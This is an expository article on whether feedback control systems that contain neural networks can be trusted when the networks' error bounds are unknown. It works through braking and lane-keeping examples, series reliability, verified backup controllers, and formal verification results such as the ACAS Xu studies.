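# Whether a control system containing a neural network can be trusted when the network's error bounds are unknown

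## Control loops, neural networks and error bounds

A control system measures a physical process and acts on it to keep it doing what its designers want. Examples include thermostats, the cruise control of a car, the autopilot of an aircraft and the program that regulates a cooling tower. Engineers traditionally built such systems from equations, which they could use to work out how far the process might stray. Increasingly, they also include neural networks. A neural network is a function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets so that the outputs match examples. Networks do some jobs that no hand-written program does well, but for most of them nobody knows how wrong the output can get. Some people argue that a single component of unknown error leaves the whole system without a guarantee. Others reply that a simpler, reliable controller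 with authority to override the network can supply the guarantee instead.

### The control loop

FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the online companion to a textbook on feedback, describes the basic loop as sensing, computation and actuation. The computation can be split into state estimation and decision, where the "state" is the set of numbers that describe the process well enough to predict what it does next. In a car on cruise control, a sensor counts wheel rotations (sensing), and a program turns the count into a speed (state estimation). A rule compares that speed with the one the driver set and picks a throttle position (decision), and a motor moves the throttle (actuation). The car speeds up or slows down, the wheel count changes, and the loop repeats many times a second.

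Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, put the same loop into three equations:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)  yₖ = h(xₖ, vₖ)  uₖ = π(yₖ, rₖ)

Here x is the state at step k, u the command, y the measurement and r the target, such as the set speed. The function f describes the physics of the controlled system, h describes the sensors, and π is the controller, or "policy". The term w is a disturbance, such as wind, and v is sensor noise.

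Engineers call a controller and the system it controls a closed loop because each command changes the next measurement. This feedback lets cruise control hold a car's speed on a hill without information about the gradient, because the drop in speed opens the throttle. But feedback can also make a system unstable, and it carries sensor noise into the motion. When a neural network controls a car using camera images, an error at one step moves the car and so changes the next image. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, therefore separate static properties, which concern one input and one output, from feedback-loop properties, which concern whole sequences of states. Methods that can determine whether a static property holds generally cannot do so for a feedback-loop property.

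### Where the network sits

A network can do the perceiving, choose the command, or predict how the controlled system will respond.

Perception is the most familiar use of neural networks in control systems. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make a pedestrian, but a network can learn this from labelled images. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for using machine learning in safety-critical work: some functions are impossible to program, and a trained model can generalise to inputs it has not seen. The typical self-driving architecture shown in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) has eight vision components, and the modules that merge their outputs may be learned too.

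A network that chooses commands can be trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts the network's weights to favour those that earn a higher score. This suits machines whose dynamics are too complicated for a hand-designed rule, such as walking robots. A network can also be trained to imitate an existing controller. Model predictive control (MPC) plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step, which can be too slow for a small onboard computer, so engineers run it offline, record its commands and train a network to reproduce them. According to Schoellig and colleagues, the network is often much faster than the original and always takes the same time to run. They say hardware applications are still few, but include production-grade control units for cars.

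In the remaining role, the network stands in for f. A physical model may be missing or too crude, for example when predicting the effect of rough terrain on an off-road vehicle, and a network can learn the missing part from recorded motion. A conventional controller then plans with the learned model. The network issues no commands, but its prediction errors still affect the vehicle's motion through the plan. Analysts treat these errors as an additional disturbance with either a known limit or a known probability distribution.

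### A car that has to stop

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle needs 50 m to stop if its brakes take hold half a second after the command and then slow it by 5 m/s every second. It covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the delay and 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m while slowing down. At a speed of v m/s, it needs 0.5v + v²/10 metres, which is 15 m at 10 m/s and 105 m at 30 m/s. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) summarises a proposed amendment that defines emergency braking as a demand for a deceleration of at least 5 m/s², the rate used here.

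The car is in its safe set as long as it has not hit the obstacle. At 20 m/s and 45 m from the obstacle, it is still in that set, yet even full braking ends in a collision at about 7 m/s. Schoellig and colleagues make the general point that a system can satisfy every constraint at one moment and already be unable to avoid violating one later. The states from which full braking can still prevent a collision form the recoverable set, and at 20 m/s the edge of that set is 50 m from the obstacle.

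The car's control system could use a network in either of two places, for example. In the first case, exact instruments measure distance and speed, and the network sets the acceleration. If it lets the car continue at 20 m/s for one second past the 50 m mark, 30 m remain, and full braking from there ends in an impact at about 14 m/s. In the second case, the network estimates the distance from a camera image, and a fixed rule applies full braking as soon as the estimate falls to 50 m. If the estimate is 10 m too long, braking starts only when the obstacle is 40 m away, and the car hits it at 10 m/s.

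Missing an obstacle is worse than misjudging its distance. In the emergency-braking system modelled in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), a neural detector triggers the brakes, so the car does not brake if the detector misses the obstacle. Distance errors have long been a problem in real cars too. In *Pedestrian Emergency Braking in Ten Weeks* (2022), a parked test car with a single camera estimated the distance to a pedestrian standing 5 to 25 m away. The estimates became less precise with range, and their noise later caused problems in the braking tests.

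### Three statements about error

A component's error is the difference between its output and the correct output. For a distance estimate the correct output is the true distance, and for a forecast it is what happens next. It is less obvious for a network that chooses commands, but if the network imitates an MPC controller, the correct output is that controller's command. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), the designer makes the MPC robust to deviations up to a prescribed size and shows that the network's deviations stay within it, so the MPC's safety also holds for the network. A network trained by model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no model of the dynamics, has no such controller to compare with. Schoellig and colleagues' overview of methods lists its errors as "not modelled explicitly" and its guarantees as "none intrinsic".

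An *error bound* is a number e that the error never exceeds for any input that meets the stated conditions. For a network that estimates a state, *GUARDIAN* (2026) writes it as |x̂ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ eᵢ, where x̂ is the estimate, x is the true state, and i runs over the quantities estimated. For a car that must start braking at 50 m, a designer who knew that the distance estimate was never more than 5 m too long could set braking to start at an estimated 55 m. The stated conditions matter as much as the number, because a bound that holds in dry daylight may not hold in fog, and one that holds only out to 25 m doesn't help this car.

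A *probabilistic bound* is weaker. It means the error stays below e with a stated probability, provided the inputs come from a stated source. The National Academies give the example of a component that outputs a set of places a pedestrian may be heading for, with a probability of 0.99. If the component is well calibrated, the set contains the true destination 99 percent of the time. The bound does not limit how far off the set may be the rest of the time, and the 99 percent figure holds only while the streets resemble those used for calibration.

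A *measured error rate* is the share of test cases that a component got wrong. Bensalem and colleagues define the quantity it estimates as the total probability, in operation, of all the inputs on which the network errs. For a component that is simply right or wrong, this probability equals the "probability of failure on demand" in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. The error rate counts all errors equally, regardless of their size.

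Suppose a network that estimates distance scores 99.9 percent on 10,000 test images, where an estimate counts as right if it is within a metre of the true distance. The score would be the same whether the ten wrong estimates were off by 1.1 m or by 100 m. An error rate of 0.1 percent can also mean frequent errors in use. If a camera takes ten images a second, the network would make one wrong estimate every 100 seconds on average at that rate.

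A network's average error is not much help either. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy curve. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest was 0.19, nearly seventy times as much. They also proved that if all one knows about the target function is that some network of a given architecture could represent it, the number of samples needed to guarantee a small error on *every* input grows exponentially with the number of inputs and the depth of the network. With 15 inputs, seven layers and modest weights, an accuracy of about a thousandth would take more samples than there are atoms in the universe. This limit can be avoided when more is known about the target's structure, but such knowledge is scarce for camera images. Ordinary training also tends to make a network less accurate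 in emergencies, because emergencies are rare and, as the National Academies point out, a procedure that minimises average loss will give up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones.

### An unknown bound is not an absent one

In a real device, the error of such a network is nearly always bounded. If the distance network can only output values between 0 and 200 m, and the obstacle is somewhere in that range, the error cannot exceed 200 m. If the car can accelerate at 3 m/s² at most and brake at 5 m/s² at most, no command is off by more than 8 m/s². Both bounds are known but useless, because much smaller errors can make the car hit the obstacle. Unbounded errors occur mostly in mathematical models, such as sensor noise with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, where an arbitrarily large error has a tiny but positive probability, so only a probabilistic bound is possible.

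A feedforward network with the usual building blocks always has a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that shifting the input by some amount shifts the output by at most L times as much. Schoellig and colleagues note that L can be difficult to estimate. Multiplying the norms of the layers' weight matrices gives an upper bound on L, but often a very loose one. L also limits only how fast the network's output changes, so bounding its error requires knowing how the true function changes and where the network is accurate.

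Usually, then, the error bound is unknown. Perhaps the distance network is never off by more than 3 m in any weather the car will meet, but nobody can show it. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) relates the network's estimate to the true state through an "unknown error function". In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) observe that YOLO and LaneNet, two widely used networks for finding objects and lane markings, come with no error specification, and that their outputs depend on light and weather in complicated ways. Their simulations of a cruise-control system built on the two networks include 45 scenarios that ended in a safety violation. Whether a bound is unknown or nonexistent matters in practice, because no amount of study will limit an unbounded error, while a proof, a measurement campaign or a narrower set of operating conditions might still establish a usable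 bound where one exists.

### What it means to trust the system

Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, define dependability as the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". This definition requires trust to be justified, and engineers accept justifications of very different strength. Whether a system can be trusted also depends on what it is trusted to do. Fink and colleagues separate functional requirements (the temperature should settle around 30°C) from safety requirements (it must never go above 60°C). A braking system that stops the car too early and too roughly is uncomfortable for passengers but still meets its safety requirement.

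The strongest justification is a guarantee, meaning a statement about the whole system's behaviour that follows from stated assumptions. For a closed loop with a network as controller, *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) requires that the system reach its goal and never enter an unsafe state, from every permitted starting state and under every permitted disturbance. Such a guarantee depends on its assumptions being true. *VISION-SLS* (2026), a method for steering by camera, offers hard guarantees on safety "given a valid overbound" on the perception error. If that bound is wrong, the guarantee no longer applies, even if the car still drives well.

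A failure rate supported by evidence, for example that fewer than one approach in a million ends in a collision, is a more modest claim because it limits how often failures happen without ruling them out. It is often the strongest claim available for large vision networks, since the formal methods do not scale to them and, according to the National Academies, verification has to rely on testing. The claim then depends on how many tests were run and how closely they resembled real driving.

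A good operating record is even weaker evidence. If a car has driven for a year without hitting anything, that is some evidence of safety, but nobody can estimate a failure rate from it without knowing how many obstacles the car met, at what speeds and in what weather, and whether its software changed during the year.

A system with a proven guarantee can still fail if its specification is inadequate. Avizienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system departs from its specification or when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. For example, a proof that a car stops within 50 m of a stationary obstacle can be correct and still offer no protection against an oncoming lorry.

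## The argument that one component without a known bound undermines the whole system

A guarantee for a control system usually starts from numbers for its parts, such as how noisy the sensors are or how late a command may arrive. A neural network with an unknown error bound leaves one of those numbers blank. Many engineers have remarked on what this does to the rest of the analysis, usually in passing and only in part. The following argument is a reconstruction from their remarks:

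1. Nobody knows how large the network's error can get.
2. The network's output reaches the actuators (the brakes, motors or valves) by way of the other components.
3. Engineers compute a bound on the whole system's behaviour from bounds on its components.
4. So nobody can give a bound for a system that contains the network.

### Where the premises come from

*Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Huang et al., 2021) says that it is often difficult to predict a perception network's behavior or to give any deterministic guarantee, such as a bound on its inaccuracy. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) calls machine-learning components "inherently unverifiable". That is too strong for small networks, some of which have proven bounds, but it is fair for the large networks in self-driving software, which are too big for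 existing proof methods.

Even an error figure measured before deployment may be wrong afterwards. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) describes how a network trained on recorded data influences which states the system visits once it is part of the control loop. Its performance then decays because those states are no longer distributed like the ones in the recordings.

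Bansal and colleagues also model how an error gets from the network to the wheels. They represent the software as a graph whose nodes are functions such as lane detection, obstacle detection and planning. An arrow from the lane detector to the planner means that the planner depends on the detector and inherits its faults with some probability. If the lane detector and the obstacle detector are both faulty, and each passes its fault on with probability 0.5, the planner becomes faulty with probability 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. Every path in the graph ends at the same node, typically the planner or the final command, so a fault in any function can affect what the vehicle does.

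Miao and colleagues saw this happen in cruise-control simulations of 54 scenarios, which combined three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather. When the simulator gave the controllers the true distances and angles, the car finished all 54 safely. When the networks supplied these values instead, it finished only nine. Nothing else had changed, so the other 45 runs failed because the controllers acted on the networks' errors.

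Computing a system's bounds from its components' bounds is so common that many papers assume it from the start. The safety filter in *GUARDIAN* takes the estimator's error bound as given, and a calibration stage after training determines its value. An older method reviewed in *ATOM-CBF* guarantees safety only for perception errors with a fixed bound. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a practice in which engineers estimate a bound on the perception error from data, then combine it with the equations of motion to compute which states the system could reach. All of these calculations need an error bound as an input.

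### Components in series

The simplest way to test the inference is to treat each component as either working or failing. Suppose a system needs all five of its components to work and their failures are independent. Four of them have a reliability of 0.999, meaning that they work on 999 occasions out of 1,000, and the fifth is a network of unknown reliability r. The reliability of the system is then

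R = 0.999⁴ × r ≈ 0.996 × r

Since r could be anything from 0 to 1, R could be anything from 0 to 0.996. Improving the other four components barely helps, because even if each had a reliability of 0.99999, the top of the range would rise only to 0.99996 and the bottom would still be zero. Without the assumption of independence, the original range becomes 0 to 0.999, which is no more informative.

The problem is that r is unknown, which is different from r being low. If tests established that the network works at least 90 percent of the time, R would be at least 0.896. That is poor reliability for most purposes, but a designer would know the minimum to expect.

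*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund et al., 2021) does a similar calculation for a deliberately simple example, in which a car drives at constant speed and has to brake for stationary objects. There are fewer than 0.01 objects per kilometre, and the perception system fails to trigger the brakes for fewer than one object in 1,000. The car therefore hits fewer than 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 objects per kilometre, or one per 100,000 km.

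This result holds even if the errors in successive sensor frames are related, as they usually are. The car hits an object only if it fails to detect the object in every frame of the approach, which cannot be more likely than failing to detect it in any one frame. But the calculation requires the miss rate. Without it, we know only the number of objects, which limits collisions to one every 100 km, and that limit would hold even for a car that never braked.

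### Errors in a feedback loop

Multiplying reliabilities covers a single pass from sensor to actuator. In a closed loop, errors can also build up from one step to the next. Let x(t) be the system's deviation from its target at step t, a the factor by which the loop multiplies that deviation in one step, and e(t) the error that the network adds:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + e(t), with |e(t)| ≤ E

Suppose a car steers towards the centre of its lane by correcting a tenth of its estimated offset at each step. Nine tenths of the true offset remain, so a = 0.9. If the network's estimate is never off by more than 1 m, the correction is never off by more than 0.1 m, so E = 0.1 m.

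Now let the car start in the centre, and let the error be as large as possible and always in the same direction. The offset is 0.1 m after one step, 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19 m after two, 0.271 m after three and about 0.65 m after ten. It never exceeds 1.0 m, because at that distance the loop removes 0.1 m per step, which is as much as the error adds. In general, when |a| is below 1, the errors add up to at most

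E × (1 + |a| + |a|² + …) = E / (1 − |a|)

and any initial offset dies away. With a = 0.9 and E = 0.1 m, the lasting deviation is therefore at most 0.1 / 0.1 = 1.0 m. The same E gives a limit of 0.2 m if a is 0.5, and 10 m if a is 0.99.

If E is unknown, the formula gives no numerical bound. If |a| is above 1, even a known E does not give a bound that holds indefinitely, because the loop enlarges each deviation. With a = 1.1, a constant error of 0.1 m leads to a deviation of 1.6 m after ten steps and 116 m after fifty.

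Most real systems have several state variables, so engineers compute a set of reachable states instead of a single limit. Wang and colleagues did this for an electric motor whose shaft speed and current both had to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. They allowed outside disturbances of up to 0.05 and started the motor at an estimated 0.45 on both variables, close to the edge of the safe set. For one controller, they could verify safety when the bound on the estimation error was 0.05, but not when it was 0.1 or more. They tried four controllers, all of which would eventually bring an undisturbed motor to rest, but one failed verification over the next 15 steps even with the error limited to 0.05.

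The researchers assumed the error bounds in this study. They computed output ranges only for small networks that classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and these networks had no connection with the motor. The study shows how a bound would be used, but doesn't establish how to obtain one for a real perception system.

### No guarantee does not mean unsafe

If the premises hold, nobody can derive a guarantee for the system by combining its components' error bounds. That is a serious problem for an engineer who has to provide a guarantee. But the system may still be safe, and there may be another way to show it.

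A failed verification doesn't show that a system is unsafe either. Wang and colleagues' method computes a set that includes every state the motor could reach, but may also include states it can't. When they could not verify the motor at an error of 0.1, the motor might have been able to leave its safe set, or the analysis might have been too coarse to rule that out.

In the driving simulations, the absence of a bound did not by itself indicate whether the car would drive safely. The networks had no error specification in any weather, yet the car finished all nine scenarios safely in clear weather and failed all 45 in the other five conditions, which Miao and colleagues had chosen for their fog and rain.

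### Whether anything can reject the output

The argument's weak point is its premise that the network's output reaches the actuators through the other components. The conclusion follows only if the output's error also reaches them in full, however large it is. Both calculations above rely on this assumption. In the series calculation, every network failure is a system failure, and in the loop calculation, all of e(t) enters the next state. Neither includes a component that can check the network's output and reject it.

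Bansal and colleagues distinguish between depending on a function and using it. A planner that steers wherever the lane detector points depends on the detector and inherits its faults, but one that checks the detected lane against an independent measurement before acting may be able to use the detector without inheriting them. According to Bansal and colleagues, safety certification standards do not allow the safety-critical layer to use unverifiable machine-learning output at all, which in effect treats all use as dependence.

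Their work extends an earlier architecture that runs a separately verified obstacle detector alongside the network, so a missed obstacle affects the planner only if both detectors miss it. If the verified detector finds 99 percent of obstacles and either detector can trigger the brakes, the car brakes for at least 99 percent of them, however bad the network is, and the unknown r no longer reduces the lower limit to zero. The same idea applies to commands when a simpler verified controller can override the network.

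But placing a component after the network is not enough if that component cannot distinguish wrong outputs from right ones. Many control systems *clip* commands, replacing any command outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Limiting a car's acceleration command to between −5 and 3 m/s² still allows the full 8 m/s² error mentioned earlier, because a command to accelerate at 3 m/s² passes through unchanged even when the car needs to brake as hard as it can. Lowering the upper limit to 1 m/s² would still allow a command that is 6 m/s² too high. Only an upper limit of −5 m/s² would rule out too little braking, but the car would then brake all the time.

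Clipping bounds the size of a command but does not make its error small. A deadband ignores signals below some threshold. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* presents deadbands as a way to stop sensor noise from circulating through the loop, but they let large errors through.

Clipping can provide a useful bound when the network only adds a correction to a conventional controller's output. Suppose the conventional controller alone gives the lane-keeping car a = 0.9, and a limiter keeps the network's contribution to at most 0.1 m per step. If there are no other errors, the car stays within 1.0 m of the centre whatever the network outputs, so the designer doesn't need to know what the correct contribution would have been. However, the limiter also prevents the network from making large corrections when they would help.

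### Working with imperfect components

In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) propose accepting that components are imperfect and calculating how their imperfections affect the whole system. These components include inaccurate neural networks, processors that finish tasks late and radio links that lose data. For example, they would let tasks miss deadlines as long as the combined effect of late tasks, estimation errors and the controller's behaviour keeps the system within a set distance of its ideal path. They also measure how widely the system's possible states spread out, because a controller with an imprecise estimate of the system's state can be dangerous even while the system is on course.

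For a linear system, Xu and colleagues compute the possible states at the next step as

x[k+1] ∈ (A + BK)x[k] ⊕ BKE

A describes how the system moves without commands, B how commands affect it, and K how the controller turns estimates into commands. E is now the set of possible estimation errors, and ⊕ means adding every member of one set to every member of the other. This is the lane-keeping calculation with more variables and with A + BK in place of a. The error is multiplied by BK before it is added to the state, so a controller that reacts more strongly to the estimate also amplifies its error.

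The effect of an error therefore depends on the controller. One of their examples is a network whose estimate may be up to 20 percent above or below the true value. If the lane-keeping controller corrects a tenth of the estimated offset at each step, it corrects between 8 and 12 percent of the true offset, so the offset still shrinks towards zero. A more aggressive controller might correct 1.8 times the estimated offset. With perfect estimates, the car overshoots to the other side, but by only 0.8 times the original offset, so the swings die out. If the estimates are always 20 percent too large, each step multiplies the offset by 1 − 1.8 × 1.2 = −1.16, so the swings grow and the car becomes unstable.

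Xu and colleagues simulated a small research racing car that had to come to rest. A small onboard network estimated the car's state within 0.02 s, but with an error of 42.53 percent. A larger network on a remote computer had an error of 21.08 percent, but took 0.1 s, plus another 0.1 s to send the data there and back. The researchers compared each network alone with a hybrid controller that used both networks' estimates as they arrived. They ran each arrangement 500 times and measured how far the car's speed deviated from an ideal run, on a relative scale. The average deviation was 113.57 for the onboard network, 41.04 for the remote network and 27.38 for the hybrid.

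The hybrid did better than either network alone, although neither network had become more accurate. It is not always the best choice, and the networks' accuracy alone does not show when it is. In a second set of simulations, with a remote delay of 0.02 s, the remote network alone scored 21.36 and the hybrid 24.23 (lower is better). When the delay doubled to 0.04 s, the remote network's score worsened to 42.66, while the hybrid's hardly changed, at 24.85.

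These results are good evidence against demanding perfection from every component, but they are not a guarantee, because the scores are averages and the simulated errors were Gaussian, which means they had no maximum size. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that many of their methods work only for linear systems, and that how several kinds of imperfection combine is still an open problem. The acceptable deviation also depends on the surroundings, since straying half a metre may be harmless on an empty road but not next to a parked lorry.

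The programme still requires some knowledge of the network's error. The reachable-set calculation needs the set E, and the racing-car simulation needed an error figure for each network. Xu and colleagues show that a system can be acceptable even when the network's errors are large, as long as their size is known.

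## Bounds that can be proved for a network in a control loop

The argument's first premise, that nobody knows how large the network's error can get, is false for some networks. A trained network is a fixed formula, so a program can use its weights to work out what it does over a whole range of inputs instead of trying samples. Such programs can now analyse controllers with a few hundred neurons. They have proved limits on what some of these networks output and, in a few cases, on which states the controlled system can reach.

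### Computing a network's output range

Most of these programs deal with rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that pass on a positive value unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a tiny example network with one input x and two ReLUs, which computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). At most one of the two terms is above zero for any x, and the output always equals the input.

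If the minus sign between the terms becomes a plus, the network outputs |x|, the size of x without its sign. Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1. The simplest way to bound the output is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a range and calculates with the ranges:

- ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1.
- ReLU(−x) lies between 0 and 1.
- Their sum lies between 0 and 2.

The true output never exceeds 1, so the computed range is twice as wide as the real one. To reach 2, both neurons would have to output 1 at the same time, which is impossible because one needs x = 1 and the other x = −1. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both neurons depend on the same x. *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* (Evans and Armellin, 2026) illustrates the same "dependency problem" by subtracting a range from itself. The answer should be zero, but for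 a range from 0 to 1, interval arithmetic gives −1 to 1.

Splitting the input range at 0 gives the exact range of the sum. For x between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the sum is between 0 and 1. The sum has the same bounds for x between 0 and 1.

To turn an output range into an error bound, the program also needs a formula for the correct output. Suppose the correct output is x². The network's error, |x| − x², is largest at x = ±0.5, where it is 0.25. With the input split just at zero, interval arithmetic shows only that the error lies between −1 and 1. Pieces 0.1 wide lower the proven bound to 0.35, and pieces 0.01 wide lower it to 0.26, close to the true maximum of 0.25.

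With one input, this takes 200 pieces. A network with five inputs and 200 pieces for each would need 320 billion. Many programs therefore split on whether each neuron's ReLU is on or off. Fixing these states makes the whole network a linear function, which is easy to bound. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ on-off combinations, and Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical programs avoid most of the splits, for example by enclosing a neuron's bent graph between straight lines. For inputs z from −1 to 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2, which allows an output of 0.5 at z = 0 although the true output is 0. The program then splits only the neurons where this slack makes the final bound too loose.

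### Following the loop step by step

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, call the checking of static properties open-loop verification and the checking of feedback-loop properties closed-loop verification. The standard closed-loop method is reachability analysis, which Wang and colleagues used for their electric motor:

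1. Take the set of states in which the system may start.
2. Compute a range that contains every command the network could give in those states.
3. Use the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every state the system could be in when the next command is due.
4. Check that set for unsafe states. If there are none, go back to step 2 with the new set.

If 50 rounds turn up no unsafe state, the system is safe for 50 steps.

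The difficulty is that each round starts from the previous round's enclosure, including any states in it that the system can't reach. For example, the lane-keeping car that corrects a tenth of its estimated offset at each step gets a perfect estimate from the network that outputs its own input. If the car starts within 1 m of the centre, it is within 0.9 m after one step and within 0.35 m after ten.

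In interval arithmetic, an offset between −1 and 1 m gives a correction between −0.1 and 0.1 m, so the new offset is between −1.1 and 1.1 m. This range is too wide because the calculation combines a car on the far right with the correction meant for a car on the far left. After ten steps the computed range extends 2.6 m to either side, so the analysis cannot show that the car stays in its lane, even though the car is heading steadily for the centre.

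The shape of the enclosure causes further growth, known as the wrapping effect. If a square set of states turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square around it has sides 1.41 times as long. Ten such turns, each followed by drawing a new upright square around the last one, make the sides 32 times as long, although the true set has not grown.

Better programs store the command as a function of the state, so that x − 0.1x becomes 0.9x and the lane-keeping error disappears. They also use shapes that can tilt. But wherever a neuron may be either on or off, they still have to split the set or use a looser bound. If every set splits in two at every step, 20 steps produce about a million sets. Published closed-loop proofs of this kind therefore tend to cover small starting sets and short times.

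### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows how much a proof about a network can leave unproved about the control loop. It takes the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and advises a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 GB, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers.

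Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of these networks. They proved in just under eight hours of computing that none of the 42 networks concerned ever advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and coming closer. They also tested whether the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit when the intruder is distant and much slower. The program proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. Seven of the ten properties held wherever the program finished, two failed on at least one network, and one remained undecided. In one failure, a network's advice for an input was inconsistent with the original table. The other failure affected 35 networks but turned out to be acceptable behaviour.

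None of these properties guarantees that the aircraft will not collide. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that they will not. Their assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from collisions, dividing all states in which the aircraft are within 500 ft (150 m) of each other at the same altitude into 1.27 million small sets. For each set, they computed where the aircraft must have been a second earlier and ran the networks to check whether they would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this until no earlier state was possible or the aircraft were more than 60,760 ft (18.5 km) apart, where encounters begin.

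Bak and Tran rounded the states to a grid before running the networks, to keep the number of cases finite. The search usually found a collision in under a minute on a large server. When they replayed the early results on the original networks without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case, the networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way in time. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path and the networks turned it back.

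These collisions do not contradict the earlier proofs, because a network that always advises a turn when an intruder is dead ahead can still advise it too late, or steer the aircraft into the path of an intruder that is not ahead. Random testing was less reliable than the search at finding collisions. When aircraft started at different altitudes, most batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained no collisions.

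Bak and Tran proved safety under narrower conditions, with the aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s (305 to 366 m/s). The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It applies only to the version with rounded inputs, and it checks for collisions once a second. When they used the original networks, they found a collision at 964 ft/s.

### Staying close to a trusted controller

Some methods avoid stepping through time. In *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, Zenati and Aouf (2026) compare the network-controlled system with a simpler reference system that engineers already trust. They write an equation for the deviation between the two and compute how large it can get.

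Their first example is a robot arm with a single joint. Gravity pulls on the arm in proportion to sin θ, where θ is the arm's angle, while the linear reference uses θ itself. The difference q = θ − sin θ is awkward to analyse, but up to 90 degrees either way it always lies between 0 and 0.364 times θ. This can also be written as

q × (0.364 θ − q) ≥ 0

An integral quadratic constraint, a general condition of this type, requires that some quadratic expression in a component's input and output, added up over time, never be negative. The analysis replaces the hard-to-analyze component with the constraint, so any result that holds for every signal satisfying the constraint also holds for the real component. Zenati and Aouf similarly treat the mismatch between the network and the reference controller as a linear part plus a remainder with its own limits.

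The arm's network had 13 hidden neurons. The result was

‖θ − θᵣ‖ < 0.04009 × ‖(r, θᵣ)‖

where r is the target, θᵣ is the reference arm's angle, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the signal's square added up over all time. The total deviation is thus about 4 percent of the size of the reference signals. The computation is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve without splitting the states into pieces.

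In the second example, a network with three hidden layers of 40 neurons controls a lander descending to the surface of Mars. The bounds were 10 to 20 percent for the three position coordinates and 1 to 2.5 percent for the velocities. In 100 simulated landings that began more than 8 km away in one horizontal direction and about 4 km in the other, the final errors stayed within 170 m and 460 m respectively.

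These percentages limit the deviation added up over time, so they allow a large deviation if it is short. A deviation of 1 radian lasting a ten-thousandth of a second contributes only 0.01. The method also defines a measure of the peak, but these percentages are not based on it, even though Zenati and Aouf use the 4 percent to draw a band that the arm should never leave. Staying close to the reference also doesn't ensure success. One of the plotted landings is labelled a failure although the lander stayed inside its predicted region. The method still requires some knowledge of the network's error, because it needs limits on the mismatch before it can start. For the lander, these limits came from a graph of the mismatch against speed.

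### Enclosing trajectories with polynomials

Evans and Armellin put the network into the equations of motion and approximate the outcome as a polynomial in the starting position. Because the polynomial preserves how the outcome depends on the start, this method avoids much of the growth in the bounds that interval arithmetic causes. Evans and Armellin scale each starting deviation to lie between −1 and 1, so no term can exceed the absolute value of its coefficient, and the sum of these absolute values bounds the whole polynomial.

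A polynomial is accurate only near the point where it was computed. When the estimated error is too large, the program halves the region and computes a new polynomial for each half. The polynomials here have degree four, so each halving cuts the error limit by a factor of 2⁵ = 32.

The first case studied was a spacecraft approaching a target in orbit, steered by a network with five layers of 32 neurons. The spacecraft could start anywhere in a box of 110 by 300 m and had to arrive within tolerances of 5 m and 0.01 m/s. The program divided the box into 35 pieces and rated 30 of them safe, covering 92.2 percent of the area. An unsafe rating means only that the computed range exceeded the limit.

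Evans and Armellin's other case was a flight from Earth to Mars controlled by a network with five layers of 64 neurons. The analysis took 478 pieces. In some directions, even a tiny shift from the planned starting point put the spacecraft in a piece where its arrival speed might be too high. They concluded that the controller might need retraining.

Their bounds are not quite proved, because the program extrapolates from the sizes of the polynomial's coefficients to estimate the part of the outcome that the polynomial misses. This estimate is reasonable when the sizes shrink steadily, but it is not a strict limit.

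### Proofs without a time limit

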